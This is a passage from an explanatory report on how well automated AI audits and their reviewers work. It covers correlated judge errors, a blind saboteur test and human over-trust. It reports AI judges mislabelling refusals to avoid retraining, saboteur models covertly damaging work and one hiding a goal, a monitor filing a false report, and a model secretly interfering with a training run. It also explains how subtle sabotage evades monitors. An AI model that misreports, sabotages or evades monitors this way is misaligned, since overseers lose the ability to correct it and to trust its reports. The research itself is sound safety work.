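A second opinion adds little if the reviewer tends to be wrong about the same findings as the agent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured shared errors among models that choose the better of two replies. On 400 pairs of replies from a standard test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93% of the time. If errors were independent, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in 0.64% of cases. These judges were wrong together 7.7 times as often as that, in about 5% of cases. When one of them was wrong, another was also wrong roughly three times out of five.

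A standard formula converts this overlap into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical). The three judges had an r of 0.56, so they were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues warn that this figure describes the loss of independent information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

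Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result by asking nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that to at most 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 29 of those. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. But most of the panel's shortfall remained after Kohli allowed for how much people disagreed about each item.

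The recheck in the previous section's example raised precision from 27% to about 87%, but it would help much less if the reviewer tended to make the same errors as the agent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, the reviewer would confirm about 17 of the 18 true findings but also 28 or 29 of the 49 false ones, and precision would be only about 38%. The 0.56 comes from judging pairs of replies, and nobody seems to have measured the correlation between an auditing agent's errors and its reviewer's.

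It's unclear how much it helps to choose a reviewer from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share substantially more errors. But in Hossain and colleagues' main test, the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Both studies found more overlap among more accurate models.

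The errors of small open models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of leading models. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% without the small models. Independent errors are useful, but a reviewer's errors can also be independent because the reviewer is inaccurate.

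Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automated judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was similar training, conventions missing from the instructions, or disagreement among the human raters. The cause would be worth finding because developers could fix unclear instructions.

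### Persuasive excuses and unwelcome consequences

A reviewing model reads another model's text, which may argue for a particular verdict. The developers of Hodoscope, the tool that compares groups of transcripts, noticed that when an agent gave a sophisticated justification for cheating on a task, the monitoring model often accepted it and didn't flag the run. They don't report a rate, but they suggest that agents and monitors may think alike because of similar training.

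Audit reports contain a lot of persuasive text, because the auditing agent has to explain why each finding matters. A reviewer that reads the transcript before the explanation, or never sees the explanation, might be harder to persuade. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by giving the same findings to reviewers with and without the agent's explanations.

A reviewer can also give a wrong verdict because it objects to what will happen next. Lynch and colleagues first suspected this when they read audit transcripts in which a Claude judge had mislabelled some of Claude's refusals to follow an instruction. They then collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused on ethical grounds to help with experiments meant to distress AI systems or with surveillance of citizens. The judges only had to decide whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct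 label was always "non-compliant".

The prompt also explained what the labels were for. When it stated that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train such behaviour out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When it stated that they would use "compliant" transcripts for this purpose instead, the model's error rate was 3.3%. The transcripts were the same, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference.

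Auditing agents have also mislabelled their targets. Lynch and colleagues asked Petri's agent to label the target at the end of an audit and told it that developers would retrain non-compliant models to stop refusing. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, all ten labels were wrong, compared with seven of ten for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for GPT-5.4. In one of the Opus runs, the report accurately described how the target had refused to run an experiment, then labelled it compliant. Someone who only counted the labels would have missed the refusal.

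Judges from other companies made fewer of these errors (GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11.1% of attempts), but the researchers had picked subjects that Claude models treat as morally important, and other models may be biased on different subjects. Leaving out the sentence about consequences reduced Claude Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6% to 27.8%. A stricter definition of compliance reduced it to 6.7% even with the sentence included, although the model then gave no usable label in about three quarters of attempts. For an audit, a missing label is much better than a wrong one, because a person can see that the case still needs a decision.

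### A blind test with three saboteurs

The best evidence on what a person adds comes from Treutlein and colleagues' test of Anthropic's pre-release audit in January 2026. They used five models based on a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code. Two of the five were benign. One was the unmodified version, and the other was trained further on documents based on Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

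The researchers made the three saboteurs by instructing a model to sabotage Anthropic's work and training new models on the transcripts. They removed the instruction and the model's private reasoning from the transcripts before training. The instruction was to do as much damage as possible for one saboteur and to be subtle for the other two. The researchers also trained one of those two on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic because of the company's misconduct. Both models meant to be subtle still sometimes sabotaged work openly.

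Samuel Bowman, one of the researchers, then had two hours to judge blind which of the five models were saboteurs, using Petri's reports, scores and roughly 2,100 transcripts. He does the same job in Anthropic's real audits. He got all five right, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

The agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the model trained to do as much damage as possible. An average can hide the evidence against the other two. Suppose a model's 2,000 transcripts have an average score of 2 out of 10 for misbehaviour. Replacing ten of them with transcripts of clear sabotage that score 9 raises the average to 2.035, which looks like noise. The written summary has a similar problem, because it has to fit ten clear cases in among hundreds of vaguer ones. In the actual test, all five models, including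 the benign ones, misbehaved more than the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Treutlein and colleagues believe that the scores alone would have exposed every saboteur if the benign models had behaved as well as the released one.

The highest scores are not diluted in this way. If 40 harmless transcripts in the example also score 9, a person who reads the top 50 will still see all ten cases of sabotage, while someone who reads 50 at random has about a 78% chance of seeing none. Bowman found the scores for "unprompted bizarre behavior" especially useful, so a reader who looked only at the sabotage scores might have missed some of the evidence.

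Reading transcripts also reveals details that a single score can hide. In one transcript, an employee tries to pressure the model into releasing another model outside the company and cites an emergency rule that doesn't exist. The model looks for the rule, doesn't find it and correctly refuses. But in its reasoning it mentions a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considers whether refusing would give it more freedom to pursue that goal later.

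The benign models also showed warning signs. In the most notable transcript, one of them, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. Bowman looked for more clear examples of sabotage but found none, which kept his estimate below 50%. In a real audit, he would have followed up on these signs.

Bowman is unlikely to have succeeded by luck. Someone guessing would get all five models right once in 32 attempts, or once in ten if they knew three were saboteurs, and he also had specific transcripts to support his verdicts. But five models are too few to establish how reliable the audit is. At 95% confidence, catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, and clearing both benign models with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The test also had only one auditor, and a less experienced one might have done worse.

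The saboteurs were easier to catch than many real ones would be. The researchers hadn't trained these models to hide from an audit, and the models also sabotaged some coding work that had nothing to do with Anthropic. The agent learned some of the models' intentions by writing the first words of their replies or reading their private reasoning, which might not work on a model that became a saboteur in some other way. These methods probably didn't decide the outcome, since Bowman also found acts of sabotage by all three models.

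A model that only did slightly worse work than it could, in ways that look like honest mistakes, would be much harder to catch. No single transcript would be incriminating, so reading the highest-scoring ones wouldn't help. An auditor would have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues haven't seen their agents do this effectively.

This limits what developers can conclude from a clean audit. Anthropic has cited its audits as evidence that its current models are unlikely to sabotage its work. To use invented numbers, suppose that before an audit there is a 2% chance that a model is an open saboteur and a 2% chance that it is a careful one. If the audit catches every open saboteur but only one careful saboteur in ten, a clean result lowers the total risk from 4% to about 1.8%, all of it from careful sabotage. Any estimate of the remaining risk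 therefore depends on how often the audit catches careful saboteurs, which this test doesn't measure.

### Work left for people

Anthropic's red-teaming agent, which found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, also relies on a person to review its many suspicious transcripts. This rate therefore measures the agent and the reviewer together, and with only ten behaviours its 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%. Anthropic's summary doesn't include the number of transcripts a person had to read for each discovery, which a developer would need to plan the work.

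The effort can be worthwhile on real models. The agent found behaviours that Anthropic described in the system card for Claude 4, including the "spiritual bliss" state, in which conversations drift towards mystical themes. Nobody had implanted that behaviour, and a person had to decide whether it was worth reporting.

In their case studies of summer 2026, Lynch and colleagues wrote scenarios, ran them with Petri, and read the transcripts themselves to pick the clearest failures. GPT-5.5 then classified 20 runs per model to estimate how common each failure was. For example, it counted 11 runs in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with a training run it objected to. The error bars cover random variation from sampling 20 runs but not mistakes by the judge model, so they understate the true uncertainty.

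Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automated judge for one of the failures. In that scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 plays an assistant at an AI company that is about to publish a misleading safety claim. Claude can't contact outsiders itself, so it turns to a nervous junior researcher. It shares evidence with her, tells her which outside channels she could use, promises support if she acts, and drafts her message, but it also tells her that it isn't asking her to be a whistleblower. Most of these messages look reasonable on their own, and a reader has to follow the whole conversation to see the pressure build up. Lynch and colleagues therefore described the pattern but gave no rate.

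### Mistakes by human readers

People who review the output of automated systems tend to trust it too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this automation bias and says its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes accepting wrong advice from missing a problem that the system didn't flag. Someone reading an audit could make either mistake, by approving an invented finding or by never opening a transcript that the agent had scored as harmless.

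Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

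Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a larger experiment on a task more like checking a report. They showed 2,784 people tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that the researchers had prepared but presented as an AI's, and asked whether the figure was correct. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typos, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for what counts.

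If audit readers are similar, they will catch altered quotations far more often than overclaimed findings, where the evidence is quoted accurately but the reasoning is wrong. But the study had no group that worked without suggestions, so the 31% may reflect how hard those cases were rather than how much people trusted the AI. Participants with a favourable view of AI accepted more of the wrong figures than sceptics did, which suggests that trust played some part.

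The design of the task also had a small effect. People rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the correct figure for each one they rejected. This hardly changed their overall accuracy, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. An audit form could have the same effect if it lets a reader approve a finding with one click but requires a written reason to reject it. Beck and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, which made no meaningful difference.

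A more promising remedy is for an audit reader to go through the transcript and write down a verdict before looking at the agent's finding. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. Reviewing this way takes longer, so it may be practical only for the most serious findings. Explanations can make people rely on an AI even more, but they help if checking the AI's answer is much easier than doing the task from scratch. A link from each quotation to its place in the log would probably help a reader more than another paragraph of the agent's reasoning.

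Even a careful reader can draw the wrong conclusion if the agent chose the evidence. Suppose the agent has 50 conversations with a target, the target flatters the user in three of them, and the agent attaches only those three to its report. The reader confirms the flattery in each and concludes that the target flatters people habitually. To correct this mistake, the reader needs to see the other 47 conversations, or at least a random sample of them.

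Reading the highest-scoring transcripts has a related weakness, because the judge's scores determine what a person sees. Hodoscope instead directs readers to actions that are unusually common in one group of transcripts. In their three case studies, Zhong and colleagues needed less than ten minutes of reading for each discovery and looked at no more than 12 actions. Two of the three problems were already known, so faults that nobody has described may take more reading to find. But a reader who uses both methods depends less on the judge.

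### How many findings to read

If nobody has time to check every finding, a random sample can show roughly how many are false, but small samples are less reassuring than they seem. Suppose a report contains 200 findings, ten of them fabricated, and a person checks 20 at random. The chance that the sample includes none of the fabricated ones is

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34

Each fraction is the chance that one more fabricated finding falls outside the sample, given that the earlier ones did. About a third of the time, the reader would find no fabrications in the sample and might wrongly conclude that the whole report is sound.

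To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of findings are fabricated, the reader needs 59 random checks that turn up no fabrications, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. For a report with 200 findings, 51 checks are enough, because each check leaves fewer findings unchecked. If one fabricated finding turns up, the reader needs 93 checks in total, with no other fabrications, to make the same claim about a long report.

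The figure of 59 clean checks assumes that the reader recognises every fabrication. If readers catch 82% of them, as Beck and colleagues' participants did with typos, the number needed rises to 72. If readers catch only 31% of overclaimed findings, it would rise to 192. Improving the check, for example by giving readers the full log, can therefore save more time than it takes.

At ten minutes per finding, 59 checks take almost ten hours. Bowman's two hours would be enough for 12, and 12 clean checks show only that the rate is probably below 22%. Developers can make better use of limited time by checking every finding that could delay a release and sampling the rest at random. The reader or a program has to draw the sample, because the calculation is invalid if the agent picks the findings or the reader starts at the top of the list.

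Random sampling is much worse at finding rare problems than at measuring common errors. In the example with 10 cases of sabotage among 2,000 transcripts, a random sample of 59 would miss all 10 about 74% of the time. Reading the highest-scoring transcripts is a better way to look for sabotage, while a random sample of the low-scoring ones gives some idea of what the judge missed. But even if 59 randomly chosen low-scoring transcripts are all harmless, up to 5% of the rest could still contain a problem, or nearly 100 transcripts out of 2,000.
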